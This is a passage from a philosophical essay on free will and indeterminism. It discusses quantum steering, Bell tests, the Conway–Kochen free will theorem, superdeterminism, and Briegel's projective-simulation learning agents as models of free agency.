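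Taggart is right that nobody can calculate the probability, but people often recognise suspicious matches without one. If two strangers' diaries matched word for word, people would suspect copying without first working out a prior probability for diaries. Also, if free agents could have produced any frequencies, their existence gives no reason to expect the ones that physics predicts, whereas the hypothesis that physical events alone produce the acts does. Taggart's argument may stop Pereboom from calling agent causation highly improbable, but it does not explain the match.

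Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, concludes that Pereboom's argument succeeds if the laws are deterministic and fails if they are statistical. Given the state of the world at the start, deterministic laws allow only one series of 30 choices between tea and coffee, while statistical laws could allow all of the roughly one billion possible series. An agent who freely produced the only permitted series would be extremely lucky. Under statistical laws, she needs only to avoid wildly improbable series, and most series of 30 coin tosses look ordinary. But she also has to avoid a series that matches her aims suspiciously well. If tea had a probability of one half each morning, and she always wanted it and always got it, the series would not look ordinary.

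### Steering with and without information

Müller's peace signs and Masi's targets fail the same test, which one can state without mentioning boxes or photons. Let S be the complete physical state just before a choice, X the choice, and A the agent's aim. The laws give X a probability that depends on S. There are two possibilities:

- **The aim makes no further difference.** Once S is known, learning A leaves the probability of X unchanged. Whatever the will adds, it cannot help the agent get what she is aiming for. Within the odds that S allows, it is as idle as the preference of an uninformed chooser.
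- **The aim does make a further difference.** Then someone who knew A could predict X better than the laws allow. With enough trials she could detect the steering, even if the overall frequencies were exactly right.

Suppose Nora writes "left" or "right" on a card, seals it in an envelope, and then raises a hand. When a friend opens the envelope, the card matches the hand almost every time. Nobody thinks this breaks a law of physics, because writing the card is a physical event, and the state of Nora's brain afterwards makes her very likely to raise the hand she named. Her aim is part of S, and she succeeds because the laws make the matching movement very likely for a brain with that aim.

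Suppose that Nora writes "through" or "reflected" on a card, and tries by willpower alone to send a photon that way at a half-silvered mirror. The Born rule gives each result a probability of one half, whatever she writes. If the photons matched 600 of 1,000 cards, the probability of doing so well by chance would be less than one in a billion. Yet the photons might have gone through exactly 500 times, so an observer without the cards would have seen nothing odd. Keeping her aim secret would not completely hide the steering, because Nora would know how often she had succeeded.

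Compatibilists can avoid this choice because they don't claim that a free agent does anything beyond what her physical state and the laws already allow for. Event-causal libertarians can avoid it too. On their view, Elena's reasons make it likely that she will stay late, and no further cause has to determine whether she does. This view still faces the luck objection, but it is consistent with the statistics of physics.

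Baker's agents avoid the coincidence by accepting the first possibility, so their aims can guide them only through the odds. Runyan's partial reply works the same way. Ellie's earlier choices guide her later ones by changing her brain, and the laws' predictions reflect that change. Goff and Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues accept the second possibility. Their agents could steer, but only if measurements inside brains would someday differ from what the Born rule predicts for the same particles alone. A libertarian could also deny, as Buchak suggested, that free acts have any physical probability, but then quantum mechanics must somehow not apply to them.

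Anscombe's varied physical forms, Clarke's point about finite runs and Masi's reordering show that an agent could leave the overall frequencies intact, but the laws require more than that, so these arguments do not by themselves avoid the choice. Müller, however, suggests that the will may arise from the physical processes themselves, rather than act on the body from outside as the cause in his program acts on the box. In that case, it would have no laws to override. The particles would then have to produce the peace signs on their own, and Müller notes that this would require the box to have some internal structure instead of a uniform mixture.

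## Whether particles could be said to choose

If a will arises from physical processes, as Müller suggests, choice might begin with the particles. In the 2000s, the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen announced a related proof that if experimenters have free will, so do the particles they measure. Their proof belongs to a line of results that the physicist John Bell began in 1964, and a simple game explains most of Bell's idea.

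### A game that particles can help to win

Ada and Ben sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. In each round a referee picks question 0 or question 1 at random for each of them, and each answers 0 or 1. If both get question 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer. They know the rules and can agree on a plan beforehand.

No plan wins more than 75% of the time. Ada and Ben win every time she gets question 0 only if her answer to it matches both of his answers. They win when she gets question 1 and he gets question 0 only if her answer to question 1 matches his answer to question 0. A plan that meets both conditions makes all four answers the same, so it loses when both get question 1. Every plan therefore loses for at least one of the four pairs of questions, and tossing coins to choose between plans doesn't help.

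Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, set out a way to do better with a pair of entangled particles, whose results quantum mechanics links even when the particles are far apart. With photons, Ada measures polarisation at 0° for question 0 and at 45° for question 1. Ben measures at 22.5° or at −22.5°. The probability that their results agree is

cos²(angle between the two measurements)

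The angle is 22.5° for three of the question pairs, and the results then agree 85.4% of the time. When both get question 1, the angle is 67.5° and the results differ 85.4% of the time. Ada and Ben therefore win about 85% of all rounds, which is the most quantum mechanics allows.

This is a version of Bell's theorem. If each photon carried a hidden state that fixed its result for every possible measurement, and neither was affected by what happened to the other, their results would amount to a fixed plan, which can win at most 75% of rounds.

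The argument also assumes that the hidden states are statistically independent of the questions. Players who knew both questions in advance could win every round. If λ is the hidden state and x and y are the questions, or in a laboratory the settings of the two measuring devices, the assumption is

P(λ given x and y) = P(λ)

Physicists often call this "freedom of choice", though it is a claim about probabilities and not about anybody's will.

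### Tests with machines and with people

Experimenters had measured winning rates above 75% since the 1970s, but their tests left two gaps. A signal might have travelled from one side to the other in time to affect the result, or the detectors might have missed so many particles that those they caught were unrepresentative. In 2015 three groups each closed both gaps in a single experiment.

*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in Delft that used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. The team completed 245 rounds in 220 hours and won 196 of them, or 80%. Players limited to 75% would do that well about 4% of the time, so this result alone was not overwhelming. The other two groups used photons and collected far more data. In *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, Shalm,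 Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015) calculated that the probability of a result like their best one was about six in a billion under any hidden plan. In *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (2015), a group in Vienna calculated a probability of less than four in 10³¹ for their result.

All three groups used random number generators to choose the settings. A generator is a physical device, so something in its past might have influenced both it and the particles. Shalm and colleagues accept that no experiment can completely exclude this.

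Bell had suggested letting people choose the measurements. On 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers did so by typing 0s and 1s into an online game, as Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018) report in *Challenging local realism with human choices*. Their 97,347,490 choices set the measurements in 13 experiments on five continents. The choices were not very random, since the volunteers typed 0 about 52% of the time and switched digits 64% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. Bell's argument allows such patterns because it requires the choices to be independent of the hidden states, not of one another. Most of the experiments strongly contradicted the idea of a hidden plan. One in Vienna compared human choices with the output of a quantum random number generator, and its results correspond to a winning rate of about 83% with either.

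Abellán and colleagues conclude that human freedom closes the gap that generators leave open, but it does so only for someone who already believes that people's choices are independent of the particles' hidden states. Brains, like generators, have a past that could have shaped their output, so a determinist can doubt the independence of either. People are also slow compared with light, which could cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, so a typed digit could usually have influenced both sides of an experiment before the measurement. The project supports the conclusion that, if the choices were independent and no influence travelled faster than light, the particles' hidden states did not fix the results.

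### The free will theorem

Conway and Kochen turned this conditional into a theorem about free will. Conway told Thomas (2011) in *John Conway* that the name dates from 19 August 2004, when he and Kochen asked each other what they had proved. They published a first version in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006) and a stronger one in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008).

The theorem concerns particles of a kind called spin 1. An experimenter can pick a direction and measure a quantity called the squared spin, and the result is always 0 or 1. The proof uses three axioms:

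- **SPIN:** Measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- **TWIN:** Physicists can prepare pairs of particles that give the same result whenever the experimenters measure them in the same direction.
- **MIN:** If two experimenters are so far apart that no light signal could pass between their measurements, each can freely choose a direction, and the choice makes no difference to the other particle's response.

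SPIN and TWIN are predictions of quantum mechanics. MIN comes from relativity, in which observers moving differently can disagree about which of two distant events came first. For some observers particle a responds before the second experimenter chooses, so for that choice to affect the response would be for the future to affect the past. (The 2006 version assumed instead that no information travels faster than some maximum speed.)

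Experimenter A measures particle a in three perpendicular directions, and experimenter B measures its twin, b, in one. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that everything earlier, including the choice of directions, fixes how each particle responds.
2. By MIN, b's response cannot depend on A's choice, nor a's on B's.
3. B could have chosen any of 33 particular directions, so the past must fix an answer from b for each.
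4. By TWIN, a's answers must agree with these wherever the directions are the same.
5. By SPIN, the answers for any three perpendicular directions must then include exactly one 0.
6. No way of assigning 0s and 1s to the 33 directions achieves this, so the supposition is false.

Kochen and the mathematician Ernst Specker had proved a version of the sixth step in 1967. Conway explained it to Thomas in terms of 33 knitting needles pushed through a box in these directions, each coloured black for 1 or white for 0. No two perpendicular needles may both be white, and any three mutually perpendicular needles must include a white one. Anyone who tries to colour them by these rules eventually reaches a needle that has to be both colours.

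Real instruments never measure in exactly perpendicular directions, but the argument still holds with small errors. If the past fixed the responses, they would have to break the rules for at least one of the 40 sets of three directions in the proof. With errors of up to one degree, quantum mechanics predicts a violation less than once in 800 experiments.

Conway and Kochen define a free choice as one that is not a function of the past. If the experimenters' choices are free in this sense, so are the particles' responses. They concluded that particles have "their own small share of this valuable commodity", and thought it natural to suppose that this freedom ultimately explains ours.

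### What "free" means in the theorem

In *Free Will in a Quantum World?*, the philosopher Valia Allori objects that a particle free in this sense is merely random within certain limits. A puppet gains no control over its movements if its strings sometimes jerk at random. She adds that the theorem cannot help libertarians much, because it assumes that the experimenters are free, which is what libertarians need to establish.

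The proof does not need human freedom. Conway and Kochen accept that a pseudo-random computer program could set the directions, provided the particles' responses do not depend on the program, though they insist that someone must still choose the program freely. But in their 2006 paper they also prove a version without any free choice, for theories that allow arbitrary starting conditions, and *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) presents the final contradiction "without any use of choice or free will". The mathematics concerns what depends on what, so calling the result freedom is an interpretation.

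Boughn (2020), in *Free Will and Quantum Mechanics*, thinks that even determinism is too vague for a theorem, because nobody could write down the function that maps the whole past of the universe to a spot on a screen. That objection seems too strong, because the past might fix the spot even if nobody could write the function down, and the proof needs only the assumption that such a function exists.

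A more damaging criticism is that the theorem excludes less than its discoverers claim. In *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) argue that it excludes only deterministic theories that obey MIN, which Bell's work had already excluded. It does not exclude Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic but violates MIN because a distant measurement can affect a particle instantly.

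Conway and Kochen had claimed that theories that involve chance fail too. If a theory uses random numbers, they argued, the numbers might as well have been listed in advance. The list would then be part of the past, the particles' responses would be functions of the past, and the theorem would apply. Allori borrows a comparison from the philosopher Tarun Menon, in which two friends playing a dice game could roll all the dice beforehand, write down the results, and play from the list.

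Drawing the random numbers in advance works for dice, but not for entangled particles. How the two responses are related depends on both experimenters' directions, and there are 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations. Conway and Kochen therefore proposed a separate list of numbers for each combination. But particle a's response could come from the right list only if it depended on B's choice, which MIN forbids. A theory that had obeyed MIN would therefore violate it once its numbers were drawn in advance.

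Goldstein and colleagues point out that the quantum predictions, taken as a theory of pure chance, satisfy all three axioms. Particle a gives each of its three possible responses with probability one third, whatever B measures, and particle b gives a 1 with probability two thirds, whatever A measures. Kochen replied that MIN should make the response itself, not just its probability, independent of B's choice. It is hard to see what this could mean if nothing fixes the response beforehand.

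Conway and Kochen also tried to separate freedom from chance by saying that free behaviour can be twinned, so that two particles give matching results, while random behaviour cannot. But a single chance event can settle both results. They call the particles "semi-free" because, in their view, the pair decides jointly. The theorem does not rule out that this "decision" is simply chance.

### Results that nobody could have known

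A winning rate above 75% also limits what anyone could have known about the answers beforehand. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that Ada will answer 0 to question 0. To win those rounds, Ben must answer 0 to both his questions. When Ada gets question 1, she must answer 0 if Ben got question 0, and 1 if he got question 1. She does not know which he got, so they win only half of these rounds, and 75% overall. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) proves that this limit holds for any strategy without signalling between the players, even one that goes beyond quantum mechanics.

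The same reasoning covers partial knowledge. If Ada and Ben win a fraction w of their rounds, an eavesdropper can predict Ada's answer to a given question with a probability of at most

2.5 − 2w

At a 75% win rate the limit is 1, so it gives no protection. The limit falls to 0.9 at 80% and about 0.79 at 85.4%. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes an imaginary device, the PR box, that would win every round without allowing any signal. Its answers would have to be as unpredictable as fair coin tosses.

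Engineers use this limit to certify random numbers without trusting the device that makes them. *Prospective applications of optical quantum memories* (2013) describes a 2010 experiment in which Stefano Pironio and colleagues obtained 42 certified bits from two trapped ytterbium ions. The ions were too close together to rule out a signal between them. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reports 256 bits from a test that ruled out such a signal, and *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reports 1,024 bits of much higher quality. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a system for public use in which several independent parties must cooperate, so that none of them controls the numbers.

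*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports a larger result. Researchers sent problems over the internet to a quantum computer with 56 quantum bits, checked its answers with supercomputers, and certified 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The certification depends on assuming limits on a cheat's computing power, whereas the Bell tests depend only on assuming that nobody can signal faster than light and that the settings are independent.

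These certificates establish more than any statistical test can, since a pseudo-random sequence could also pass such a test. They show that nobody could have predicted the results, but something may still have determined them. Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, is consistent with the certificates because nobody can know the particles' positions precisely enough to predict the results.

### Why steering would send messages

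Even if a particle's response is a choice, relativity gives a reason to doubt that anyone could influence it. Suppose Ada stays on Earth while Ben takes his half of many entangled pairs to Mars, more than three light-minutes away. If both measure at the same angle, their results always agree, so each result carries one bit of information about the other. But neither Ada nor Ben chooses that bit, and Ben learns nothing from his results about what Ada is doing, because he gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever angle she uses. If Ada could influence her results, she could use them to signal to Ben faster than light, which relativity rules out.

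If Ada had the power that Nora wanted at the half-silvered mirror, to make a photon go the way she wills, she could send a message to Ben on Mars instantly. She would will a 1, and Ben would get a 1. Even if her photons went her way only 51% of the time, she could will the same result for 10,000 pairs, and Ben could read her message from the majority with about 98% reliability.

By willing a result, Ada might instead break the link between the photons, leaving Ben's results random. She could not send him a message this way, but when they compared results, they would find that these no longer always agreed. A defender of steering could also say that wills affect only particles that are not entangled with anything distant. That is consistent, but it adds a rule that quantum mechanics does not contain.

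A photon that "chose" without regard to anybody's wishes would send no message. So if entangled particles choose, and signals cannot travel faster than light, their choices must be uninformed by anything an experimenter could use to encode a message.

### Minds in electrons

Some thinkers accept that particles choose in a very simple way, a form of panpsychism, the view that mind, or something like it, exists throughout nature. Peirce's claim that chance is feeling seen from outside was an early example. In *Process and Reality* (1929), the British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described the world as made of brief events, each taking account of its past and settling what it will become. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that "mind is already inherent in every electron", and that what we call chance in electrons differs only in degree from human choice.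 Masi and the philosopher Tam Hunt have defended similar views.

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin develop the idea more technically by identifying conscious experience with a quantum state. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or read it completely from outside, which they take to explain why experience is private. They locate free will in the step from this private state to a public result that nobody could have predicted.

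The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that electrons have no inner states that could change, and that it is hard to have an inner life with only one thought. If electrons had extra internal states, she argues, particle collisions would have revealed them, because the number of available states affects how many particles a collision produces. Chemistry also suggests that electrons have no extra states. The lowest energy level of an atom holds two electrons, because spin has two possible values and no two electrons can be in exactly the same state. If electrons had another internal property with two values, that level would hold four.

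Panpsychists can reply that an electron's position and spin do change. An electron that has just given "up" in a spin measurement will give "up" again if someone repeats the measurement, so its quantum state does reflect its past. But physicists already use that state to calculate the probabilities with the Born rule. On the standard account, nothing else about the electron or its history helps to predict what it will do.

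Hossenfelder's objection therefore counts heavily against the idea that electrons remember or deliberate, but much less against the idea that they have momentary feelings that leave the statistics unchanged. No experiment could detect or rule out such feelings. A panpsychist may have other reasons to believe in them, such as the difficulty of explaining how consciousness could arise from matter without it. But billions of such feelings, with no memory to give them a character, do not obviously add up to a person deciding whether to tell the truth.

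### Refusing the independence assumption

Superdeterminism avoids both undetermined particles and faster-than-light influences by denying that the settings are independent of the hidden states. It claims more than determinism, because in a deterministic world the settings and the hidden states could both have been fixed long ago and still be unrelated, like the digits from a pseudo-random program and tomorrow's weather. Superdeterminism adds that they are correlated in just the way needed to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

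The correlation can be small. In the game, every hidden plan fails for at least one pair of questions. Suppose four plans, each failing for a different pair, were used equally often. If each plan's losing pair came up in 14.6% of the rounds that used that plan, instead of 25%, Ada and Ben would win 85.4% of the time without quantum help. The mutual information between plan and questions would be only about 0.046 bits per round.

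But the correlation would have to appear however the experimenters chose their settings, linking photons in Vienna to electronic noise in one test and to thousands of strangers' phones in another. Some physicists have used light from distant stars to choose the settings, so any common cause must have occurred long ago. Abellán and colleagues note that if the light came from the edge of the visible universe, events across all of history would have to be coordinated to produce the correlation.

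Conway and Kochen see a threat to science in general. Researchers who test a drug toss coins to decide which patients get it, and they assume that the tosses are unrelated to the patients' health. If the treated patients recover, a sceptic could say that the drug happened to go to patients who would have recovered anyway. Nobody takes this seriously, and it is fair to ask why the same excuse should be acceptable for photons.

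Hossenfelder, who defends superdeterminism, answers that the correlation might occur only in quantum measurements and not in drug trials. That is possible, but it needs a law that explains why the correlation appears only there and never raises the winning rate above 85.4%. Without such a law, superdeterminism could accommodate any result. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) tries to meet this kind of demand with a weaker notion of choice, on which experimenters could have chosen differently but not independently of everything else. It aims for a deterministic theory that would predict individual results better than quantum mechanics does. If it succeeded, that would be a good reason to give up independence.

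## How memory can make a random process part of an agent

Whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or reflects off it does not change the odds for the next photon. In an animal or a robot, however, memory can let the result of one random event change the odds of later ones. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2011) argues that a primitive kind of freedom can arise when random processes operate within such a memory.

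Briegel, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, starts with an agent that follows a fixed program, which few people would call free. Making some of the program's steps random doesn't help, because the agent then becomes "the slave of a random program". An agent with a memory depends less on its immediate surroundings, but if it only replays old episodes, its past determines what it does. Briegel therefore uses chance to vary what the agent recalls before it acts. He does not claim to explain consciousness or human free will.

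### A random walk through memory

Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe such an agent in detail. Their example is a robot that guards a row of doors. An attacker stands at one door, shows the robot an arrow, disappears, and comes back one door to the left or right. The robot has to get to that door first, but nobody has told it what the arrows mean. Its memory is a network of fragments, or "clips", each of which records something it has seen or done. A round goes like this:

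1. The robot sees an arrow, which activates the clip for that arrow.
2. The activity hops at random to a linked clip, with stronger links more likely to carry it.
3. When the activity reaches the clip for a movement, the robot makes that movement.
4. If the robot blocks the attacker, it gets a reward, which strengthens the links that the activity used.
5. Every link also drifts slightly back towards its starting strength, so the robot gradually forgets.

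Each link from a clip c to a clip c′ has a weight h, which normally starts at 1. The hopping rule is

probability of hopping from c to c′ = h(c, c′) ÷ (total weight of the links leaving c)

In the basic version, the update rule is

new h = h − γ(h − 1) + reward

The reward applies only to links that the activity has just used. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the robot forgets.

The robot can also try again before it moves. A tag on each link records whether its last use led to a reward. If the activity reaches a movement without a favourable tag, the robot returns to the arrow and tries another hop. If each hop has a 75% chance of reaching the right movement, and that movement already has a favourable tag, a robot with two tries gets it right about 94% of the time, since both tries fail only once in 16. The hops are as random as before, but the robot's record of past results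 makes its behaviour more reliable.

Links between similar clips let the robot apply what it has learned to new situations. If it has learned what red arrows mean and then sees a blue one, the activity can hop from the blue arrow to the red arrow of the same shape, and from there to the right movement. The robot then learns faster than it would from scratch. If these links become too strong, the activity can bounce between red and blue for so long that the robot arrives late.

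The network can also form clips of things that have never happened. In another version, the robot has learned to move left, right, up and down, and the attacker starts moving diagonally, up and to the right. Moving right or up earns the robot a reward of 1. Doing both at once would earn 4, but the robot has never tried it. Once its links to "right" and "up" are both strong, the model merges them into a new clip that runs both motors, and the robot discovers the better move. Briegel and De las Cuevas regard this as an elementary form of creativity, although they wrote the rule for merging clips themselves.

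*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* describes such agents as making their "own decisions", meaning that they develop their own responses because nobody programs them in advance. That is true of the robot's habits, but its designers still chose what it can do and what counts as a reward.

### What ten rewards leave behind

A smaller example shows how much the past can affect an act. A robot sees the same signal every time and goes left or right. Both links start with a weight of 1. Going left earns a reward of 1, going right earns nothing, and the robot never forgets. The probability of going left is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one reward, and 3/4 after two. After ten rewards the weights are 11 and 1, so the probability is 11/12, or about 92%. Earning ten rewards takes about 13 rounds on average.

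A twin that earned ten rewards for going right has a probability of only 1/12 of going left. Suppose an observer meets one of the two, with no idea which, and sees it go left. The odds are now 11 to 1 that going left is what used to earn it rewards. Whichever way the robot goes, its act carries this much information about its past:

1 − (11/12 × log₂ 12/11 + 1/12 × log₂ 12) ≈ 1 − 0.41 = 0.59 bits

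A fair coin's next toss carries none. The twins were identical when they started, and only their histories make them different now.

A strong memory can also make the robot slow to adapt. If the rewards switch from going left to going right, a robot with weights of 11 for left and 1 for right needs about 42 rounds, on average, before it is equally likely to go either way. Forgetting speeds this up but makes the robot somewhat less accurate. With γ at 0.02, the robot would eventually choose correctly about 98% of the time, and with γ at 0.1, only about 90%. Briegel and De las Cuevas found the same trade-off when they simulated a thousand robots and reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds.

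### Three answers to the replay argument

In 2015 Briegel and Thomas Müller used projective simulation to answer van Inwagen's replay argument, which likens an undetermined choice to a coin toss. They accept that nobody can explain why the activity hopped to one clip and not another, but they give three reasons for attributing the resulting act to the agent:

- **The agent is not a point.** A single probability for the act leaves out everything that happens in the agent between seeing and acting. No coin toss takes it straight from one to the other.
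- **The probabilities record its history.** The robot goes left 11 times out of 12 because going left has worked before. Each random hop follows links that its own past has shaped, and its result can shape them further.
- **The agent is an open system.** It constantly interacts with its surroundings, so a rerun that started with only the agent in the same state might go differently because, for example, a cosmic ray hit it.

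The appeal to open systems is the weakest of these. In van Inwagen's story, God returns the whole universe to its earlier state, including anything already heading toward the agent. If the cosmic ray is undetermined, it only adds another chance event. Briegel and Müller do not rely on this point alone.

The appeal to history is better because it distinguishes the robot from a roulette wheel attached to a pair of legs. The wheel's odds would not reflect what had worked for it. But the robot's history explains its odds, and van Inwagen's question is about what happens once those odds are set.

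Müller and Briegel (2018) develop the point about what happens inside the agent with an example in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*. A cat sits on the floor beside a sunny desk, where her owner is typing. She remembers the warmth of the sun on the desk, then either jumps up or remembers getting attention the last time she interrupted. If she remembers the attention, she then either jumps up or remembers being brushed off the desk. If she remembers being brushed off, she either walks away or thinks about the warmth again. Each alternative has a probability of one half.

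| What the cat remembers | What she does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Jumps | 1/2 |
| Warmth, attention | Jumps | 1/4 |
| Warmth, attention, being brushed off | Walks away | 1/8 |
| Warmth, attention, being brushed off, warmth | Jumps | 1/16 |

Longer paths are also possible, and over all paths she jumps with a probability of 6/7 and walks away with a probability of 1/7. She walks away only when she has just remembered being brushed off, which gives her a reason to leave. She never chooses directly between jumping and leaving, because at each point before she jumps, her alternative is to go on thinking. Someone who knew only the total probabilities would miss this and might compare her to a loaded die.

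This improves on Mele's picture of a tiny roulette wheel in the head, because whatever the cat does follows from a suitable memory. But if God replayed the scene a thousand times from the start, the cat would jump in about 857 runs, and only her random hops would distinguish those runs from the others. The memory explains why she jumped, but nothing explains why it came to her in this run. Similarly, Anna's answer to a job offer depended on whether a thought about her father happened to occur to her.

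Müller and Briegel limit their claim to "free agency", which does not require moral responsibility and which they also attribute to crows. A free agent must affect what happens, must not respond rigidly, and must adapt through experience. Its actions must also make sense for it, and they hold that this is so if the agent acts on its own considerations and develops them in a meaningful way. A thermostat is too rigid to qualify, and a lottery machine is too erratic.

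The immune system is a harder case. Edwards explains in *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will* that the body makes about a billion B cells a day, each with its own antibody. Enzymes cut and shuffle the genes for these antibodies, largely at random. Cells whose antibodies fit a microbe multiply. Some vary the antibody further, and some remain as a memory in case the microbe returns. Edwards offers this as a model for how a brain might generate and select options, but asks "who" would do the choosing.

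The immune system has chance, memory and something like reward, and its responses usually serve the body well. Yet few people would say that it acts freely. Müller and Briegel could answer that it has no considerations, but in their model a "consideration" is an active clip that the agent need not interpret or reflect on. Unless a consideration requires something more, which their model does not yet include, it is hard to see why a stored antibody design could not be one too.

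### The draw that remains

A more general objection applies even to an agent that does have considerations. Suppose an observer knows the robot's whole history, and therefore knows that its weights are 11 and 1. Nothing else about the past will help her predict its next move:

P(left given the weights and the history) = P(left given the weights) = 11/12

The robot has no information to guide its choice within those odds. Its choice carries 0.59 bits about its past, all of which come from the weights. That is 0.41 bits less than if the robot always followed the stronger link, and the random draw accounts for the loss. The information in the weights, rather than the indeterminism, seems to connect the choice to the robot's past.

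Randomness helps the robot adapt when the rewards move. A robot that always followed the stronger link, and never forgot, would keep turning left forever after the rewards had moved to the right. The random robot tries the right about once in 12 rounds at first, so it can discover the change. Briegel makes a similar point when he says that an agent's meaningful choice comes from the room to vary what it has done before, not from "randomness per se". This is a good reason to have variation, but it does not show that the variation must be undetermined.

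Another reply is that the robot stores the result of each draw, and these stored results shape its later choices. Suppose that going left and going right each earn a reward of 1. The robot then works exactly like the urn that gains another ball of the colour drawn each time, so two robots of the same design in the same surroundings can settle into different habits. On average, a robot's eleventh choice carries about 0.22 bits of information about its first ten. This information is about the robot's own earlier choices, since the surroundings never favoured either side.

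If the draws were undetermined, nothing before the robot existed fixed which habit it would form. Source incompatibilists want an agent's character to begin partly with the agent, and in that case some of the robot's character does. The robot makes each draw without information, and the outcome then informs every later choice.

A critic could accept all of this and still object that a habit can begin in an agent without being under its control. The robot did not select the draws that formed its habit, just as Mele's child did not select the luck in his early decisions. When one option is better, rewards favour the draws that worked, but the robot didn't decide what would count as a reward either. The reply succeeds in making past draws part of who the agent is, but is less successful in showing that any particular draw was up to the agent.

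### Would pseudo-random numbers do?

Briegel calls quantum chance a "safeguard" that ensures true indeterminism, but accepts that the principles of projective simulation can be understood without it. In 2015 he and Müller conceded that an agent using pseudo-random numbers would behave much the same in most situations. Their agent relies on chance but can probably tolerate some determinism, which reverses the familiar compatibilist claim that a deterministic agent can tolerate some chance.

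They also argued that a pseudo-random generator would be only accidentally related to the agent's development, because nothing in its calculations helps to explain what the agent does. That seems right, but it is equally true of a radioactive source. In either case, we would explain the robot's behavior by its weights and rewards, and treat the draw simply as random, without explaining how it was produced.

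In their later paper, Müller and Briegel give a more practical reason to avoid pseudo-random numbers, which would stand in the way of quantum versions of the model. *Demonstration of quantum projective simulation on a single-photon-based quantum computer* (2024) reports one such version, and *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses a generalised form of projective simulation to analyse how quantum learning models work. Quantum versions may deliberate faster, but an ordinary computer can calculate the same probabilities, though slowly, and draw from them with pseudo-random numbers. Speed is useful to an agent, but incompatibilists don't think determinism takes it away.

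The choice of generator matters most to where a habit comes from. If the numbers are pseudo-random, the starting digits determine which way the robot will turn in every round, given its surroundings, so its preference for the left traces back to whoever or whatever set those digits. If the draws are undetermined, the preference traces back no further than the draws. An incompatibilist will care about this difference even if the two robots behave identically, and a compatibilist probably won't. The model cannot show which of them is right, and Müller and Briegel say they defend only the claim that free agency is possible in an undetermined world, not that it is impossible in a determined one.

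Briegel and Müller asked whether an outside observer could tell the two kinds of agent apart. In principle she could, if she knew the design of the generator. Suppose the generator starts from 128 binary digits, so that it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible starting points. If she saw 150 of the agent's fifty-fifty draws, she could check whether any starting point produces them. The probability that truly random draws would match one by accident is less than one in four million. But even at a billion billion starting points a second, the search could take ten trillion years.

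Someone who can open the robot can test it more easily by saving its memory and the state of its generator, letting it choose, restoring both, and letting it choose again. This is van Inwagen's replay, carried out by a person instead of God. A pseudo-random robot will make the same choice every time, while the choices of one with a quantum source will usually vary. Variation would not prove indeterminism, because in Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, the choices would depend on particle positions that the tester had not restored.

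Schilling, in *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, proposes a different comparison, between two artificial neural networks with the same design, training data and speed. One would use pseudo-random numbers during learning, and the other would use numbers from a quantum source such as radioactive decay. Schilling hypothesizes that an unknown principle creates order in complex systems by acting within the limits of quantum uncertainty. If the quantum network learned faster or more accurately, that would be a first sign of such a principle. Equal performance would count against it. Schilling reports no results yet.

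Standard physics gives no reason to expect a difference if the pseudo-random numbers are good enough. A fair test would also need many runs, because networks trained from different random numbers vary anyway. If accuracy typically varied by half a percentage point between runs, a hundred runs of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points. Schilling suggests that existing networks built from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on their past, might provide an early clue. But these networks also compute differently from ordinary software, so any advantage might not come from chance.

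A difference would be remarkable, because it would mean something was steering quantum events in a way the Born rule does not allow. A tie would not count against Briegel and Müller's account, which needs the draws only to be undetermined, whether or not they help the agent.

### Mitchell's organisms and Tse's neurons

In *Free Agents* (2023), Kevin Mitchell gives a longer account of how living things came to have reasons. Even a bacterium such as *E. coli* combines chance with a little memory. It swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It also compares the level of food chemicals around it now with the level a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if conditions are improving. If half its new directions lead towards food, and it swims for an average of two seconds in those directions and one second in the others, it will spend two thirds of its swimming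 time heading towards food, even though it picks each direction at random.

On Mitchell's account, evolution and learning have built much richer information of this kind into animals with brains. A pattern of nerve activity has its effects because of what it means to the animal, such as food or danger, and many patterns that differ in detail could mean the same thing. When the organisation of the whole animal determines what physics leaves undetermined, the animal acts for its own reasons, which it has inherited from its ancestors and accumulated over its lifetime.

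The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, in *Determined* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from similar biology. He sees no room for free will if an animal's reasons come from genes, upbringing and surroundings that it did not choose. Mitchell can reply that people also revise their reasons, though Sapolsky would ask where the ability to revise them came from. The commentary *The Disutility of Indeterminism* agrees with Mitchell that evolved agents have robust causal powers of their own, but objects that Mitchell and Potter have not shown what indeterminism adds. The bacterium lends some support to this objection, since it would reach its food just as well if its tumbles were pseudo-random.

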